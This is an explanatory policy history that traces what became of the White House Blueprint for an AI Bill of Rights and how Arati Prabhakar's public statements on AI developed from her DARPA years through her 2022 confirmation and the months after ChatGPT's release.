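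The Chamber was right that the only formal request for comments had concerned biometrics, but OSTP had also consulted through meetings, panels and a public email address, and companies had taken part. OSTP deliberately made the definition broad, and the second half of the scope test narrows it. The Chamber had a fair point about missing audit standards, but it quoted OSTP selectively when it objected to giving journalists and auditors "unfiltered access to the full system". It left out OSTP's condition that access must respect privacy, security and intellectual property law.

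Venkatasubramanian had heard a broader version of the complaint inside the government, where some colleagues asked why the drafters were being so negative about technology. He compared the protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely. OSTP did not estimate how much the testing and reporting would cost a small company, saying only that the measures should be proportionate to the risk of harm. Business opinion was divided. In a collection of favourable reactions, OSTP (2022) quoted two software trade groups, BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association.

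### What became of the Blueprint

The document first influenced other federal guidance. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. At the launch, Nelson (2023) said in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson* that OSTP had contributed extensively to the framework and that NIST had helped work out the Blueprint's specific practices.

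Some of the protections later became binding on the federal government. In February 2023 Biden's Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, used a definition of algorithmic discrimination very close to OSTP's and directed agencies to protect the public from it. Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, followed in October and named the Blueprint as a source of minimum practices for federal agencies. OMB turned these into requirements in March 2024. An agency whose AI affected people's rights had to test it, look for discrimination, notify people and offer human review. Neither order placed these duties on private companies.

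Trump revoked both orders on 20 January 2025. The Blueprint had never been official policy, so he did not need to revoke it, and it is now on the National Archives' frozen copy of Biden's White House website. In April 2025 OMB issued new rules that kept testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for the government's high-impact uses of AI, but dropped the specific requirements on algorithmic discrimination and opting out. The same month, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against practices that affect groups unequally without proven intent to discriminate. A hiring tool that marks down the word "women's" could easily fall into that category.

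In 2026 no federal law guarantees the five protections as a set. Older laws still cover parts of them. The rejected applicant can sue the employer for discrimination herself, and lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Some states have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and has barred them from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

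## What did Prabhakar say about AI before taking office and in the first months there?

In 2016, when she ran DARPA, Prabhakar worried mainly that AI systems made baffling mistakes. As a nominee in 2022, she wrote about privacy and civil rights, which also concerned the OSTP staff then finishing the Blueprint. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she said that rich companies were driving the most advanced research and that AI had to do more than serve business.

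### Radar, helicopters and hacking machines

In *Faster Than Thought*, a February 2016 interview with Breaking Defense, Prabhakar explained how DARPA hoped to use AI against enemy radar. At the time, an aircraft that met an unfamiliar signal recorded it for experts back at base, who might need months or years to work out a response. By then the enemy could have changed the signal with new software. DARPA wanted equipment on the aircraft to learn what the enemy was doing, predict the next move and adjust the jamming in time. Prabhakar said this would use techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

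Her deputy, Steven Walker, described another use, in which a computer would track a battle too fast and complicated for a person to follow and offer the commander two or three courses of action. The interviewer objected that in Washington the staff who choose the options often make the real decision, and asked how DARPA would keep the commander from becoming a rubber stamp. "You've put your finger on one of the biggest issues," Prabhakar replied. She said the issue was trust in what the machines reported and proposed, and that much of deep learning, the method behind the recent advances in AI, did not yet have a rigorous theory. Its solutions sometimes violated common sense, she said, because the systems lacked context. As an everyday example, she gave Apple's voice assistant, Siri, which she said was amazing at first and much less so after three questions.

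She was more confident about some other software. DARPA's researchers had rebuilt the core of a military helicopter's mission computer, and expert hackers who already controlled its camera program could not reach the flight controls. Prabhakar said the researchers could prove mathematically that they had closed the obvious routes. Nobody could offer a comparable proof for deep learning, which is presumably why the missing theory bothered her.

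She made a similar point at an Atlantic Council event, probably on 2 May 2016. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, she said the best systems could analyse images better than people, but when they failed they were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She thought films and popular products had given the public an exaggerated idea of AI's progress. DARPA was funding research on systems that could explain their own limits, tell causes from correlations and apply what they learned in one field to another.

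That August in Las Vegas, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament between systems built to find and repair software security flaws without human help. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company, won $2 million with a system called Mayhem. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem was also the first machine invited to the main tournament at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

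In her remarks at the ceremony, which appear in the Department of Defense's *DARPA*, Prabhakar hoped for "some foundation of cybersecurity" but not invulnerability. The programme's manager, Mike Walker, said the machines worked only on a very simple operating system and had found bugs less complex than those in real software. Six years later, Prabhakar told Cantwell that research would produce more automated defences against hackers, an approach DARPA had already tried under her leadership.

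She did not mention discrimination or privacy in any of these remarks. But she was talking about weapons and computer security, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thought.

In January 2017, Prabhakar's last month at DARPA, Wired published her essay *The merging of humans and machines is happening now*. That November she spoke at a Stanford symposium called "AI, Automation, and Society". Both are on the list of publications and talks she submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2022. No later title on the list mentions AI, and several are about climate change or how to organise research, the subjects she worked on at Actuate.

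### Her testimony and written answers in July 2022

In the committee's questionnaire, Prabhakar had to name the top three challenges facing OSTP. The first was to strengthen the government's existing work in science and technology. The second was to find new approaches to the country's most pressing problems, which she listed as pandemics, public health and cancer, climate change, economic and military competitiveness, and opportunity and equity. The third was to give OSTP's staff a respectful place to work. She did not mention AI.

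Her prepared statement came slightly closer to the subject of AI. It contains a similar list of challenges, credited to Biden, that also includes "the erosion of privacy and trust". That phrase could cover AI, but it could also cover data brokers, hackers and social media, and she did not explain what she meant. She left the list out when she spoke, though she later referred to "the dark side of the information revolution" in an answer to Fischer.

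Cruz asked Prabhakar in writing which of five areas Biden had set for OSTP mattered most, and she declined to choose. The areas were the lessons of the pandemic, climate change, technological competition, sharing the benefits of science with all Americans, and the long-term health of American research.

AI came up at the hearing. Cantwell named it among the technologies that OSTP would have to help coordinate under a pending bill. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Prabhakar to commit to supporting both AI research and the safe testing of self-driving vehicles. She said yes, but then talked only about the vehicles, and she never used the words "artificial intelligence" in her spoken testimony. She said that researchers found the vehicles exciting and companies saw a market, but that the fundamental question was safety. Self-driving vehicles might reduce traffic deaths, but they would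 raise different safety problems, which people had to understand first: "if we don't really have that safety, then we don't have it." She had made a similar point in 2016 about machines that fail in ways people do not.

She said more in her written answers to Wicker, who asked how she would engage with the quantum and AI industries and whether she would avoid favouring particular technologies. She replied that OSTP's efforts would "embrace a wide variety of technical approaches and actors" as it promoted technologies essential to national and economic security, but she did not mention any risks.

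Cruz asked more broadly about the greatest promises and challenges of AI and machine learning. He also quoted a national commission that had called AI the "quintessential 'dual use' technology" because it has both civilian and military uses. The government already tried to stop the spread of other dual-use technologies, including those used in rockets, and Cruz asked whether it could control AI similarly and what the controls would look like.

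In a four-sentence written answer, Prabhakar said AI was already "unleashing economic growth and transforming military power" for both the United States and its competitors. She added that its use posed risks to Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so it was vital to design, build and implement AI responsibly. She wrote that AI depended on algorithms, data and computing power, and that "a variety of controls" could protect each. She promised to continue OSTP's work on responsible AI and to consider every policy that might preserve the country's lead.

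So she thought controls were possible but did not describe any. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted one of her three ingredients, computing power, by limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Her answer described the use of AI as a threat to people's rights at home and a source of strength for competitors abroad. She did not discuss its use by criminals or terrorists, or the possibility that people might lose control of it.

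Fischer asked whether the country had gaps in its ability to test AI and autonomous systems. Prabhakar agreed that testing was important for trust. She pointed to a task force, co-chaired by OSTP, that was considering whether a shared national resource could help more researchers develop and test AI. She also promised to support an AI Bill of Rights, as she had in her answers to Blumenthal.

Nominees usually prepare written answers with help from administration staff, and Prabhakar gave several senators the same passages almost word for word. Her written answers are so better evidence of the position she was willing to take than of her own thinking. Her spoken remarks to Peters probably reflect her instincts more closely.

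### Computing power for researchers

The task force that Prabhakar had mentioned to Fischer finished its work after she took office. Congress had ordered the study in 2020, and it began under Lander. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) scheduled the final report for November 2022. OSTP and the National Science Foundation released the report on 24 January 2023.

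The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics, students, nonprofits and small companies access to computing power, data and software that were often available only at rich companies and universities. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that would pay for the computing and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years, so that the equipment did not fall out of date. Users would have to take regular training on privacy and civil rights, in line with the Blueprint, and an ethics board would help set the criteria for judging research proposals.

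Prabhakar and Sethuraman Panchanathan, the foundation's director, wrote in the covering letter that AI could help with food production, climate change, poverty and cancer. They also argued that the high cost of research kept many people and ideas out of the field, and that this contributed to the biases in AI systems. On this view, wider access would make AI fairer as well as more useful. The argument is only partly convincing, because a more varied group of researchers might have noticed the bias in the Blueprint's hiring tool sooner, but the data would have been just as skewed.

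Prabhakar's statement in the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) was entirely hopeful. She said that AI advances "hold tremendous promise for tackling our hardest problems" and that the country would realise that promise only when many more kinds of researchers had access. Alexander Macgillivray, the principal deputy chief technology officer, brought up the Blueprint and the need to keep AI from harming Americans' rights. Press offices often divide points among officials this way, so the contrast may not mean much.

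ChatGPT had been public for eight weeks by then, but neither the letter nor the press release mentions it. The task force had done most of its work before the chatbot's release.

### The months after ChatGPT

According to Quartz, Prabhakar told Wired in 2024 about showing ChatGPT to Biden. His first request was about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, his home state. He had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from New Jersey, at a ceremony on 21 March 2023, so the demonstration probably took place around then. They asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, and it began "OK, kiddo". They then had it write a legal brief for a Supreme Court case. Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, in the Oval Office. Prabhakar was telling an amusing story a year later, and it gives little idea of what either of them thought about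 the technology's dangers at the time.

Prabhakar's speech at Biden's Summit for Democracy on 30 March 2023 is better evidence. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that she announced a resource centre that would build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. She also said the administration wanted to create the research resource that the task force had proposed. "Deep-pocketed companies" were driving the most advanced research, she said, and "We need AI to do much more than just serve business interests." In January she had asked for more people to have access to the tools, and now she was also questioning whose purposes the technology served.

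On 4 April Biden met the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Prabhakar co-chaired, to discuss AI. In brief public remarks, he praised the Blueprint's approach. Miller (2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*) reported that Biden also told companies to deal with the risks to the economy and national security before selling AI products. The discussion that followed was private, so it is not clear what Prabhakar advised.

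The administration did much more on AI in May, mostly through institutional announcements. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day the administration announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes and said that several companies would let the public test their models at the DEF CON conference. On 13 May the science council asked for public comments to help its new working group on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. The White House notice *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023) describes the group as building on existing efforts, including January's report on the research resource. On 23 May OSTP published an updated national plan for AI research and asked for comments on a national AI strategy.

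By summer, AI had become a visible part of Prabhakar's job. On 20 June she sat beside Biden at a meeting with AI experts in San Francisco. In an August interview, published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks...* (2023), the Associated Press described her as an expert Biden turned to with questions about AI. On 14 September she testified at a House subcommittee hearing on how federal agencies were using the technology (Testimony of Arati Prabhakar).

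### The risks and benefits she named

Prabhakar discussed safety more consistently in her own words than any other AI risk. She talked about unreliable machines in 2016 and unproven vehicles in 2022. She began addressing discrimination and privacy in her statements on AI once she was nominated, mainly in written answers that followed OSTP's existing policy. The January 2023 letter covered both bias and personal freedoms, but she co-authored it with Panchanathan.

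She was slower to discuss deliberate misuse. Her answer to Cruz covered the military power of foreign competitors, but not fraud, propaganda or attacks by private groups. In May 2023, the science council's working group asked the public how to counter AI-generated disinformation.

Loss of control over AI does not appear in the hearing answers or the January letter. The omission was unremarkable in July 2022, when few American officials talked about this danger. The danger became harder to overlook on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter that raised it and asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Prabhakar did not address the argument in the remarks that Ambrose reported from the following week.

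Her account of the benefits changed too. At DARPA she had wanted AI to speed up reactions in battle and make software more secure, and in July 2022 she wrote that it could bring economic growth and military power. That month she also named cancer and climate change among the country's most pressing problems, but didn't suggest that AI could help with either. Six months later she signed a letter saying that AI could help with both.
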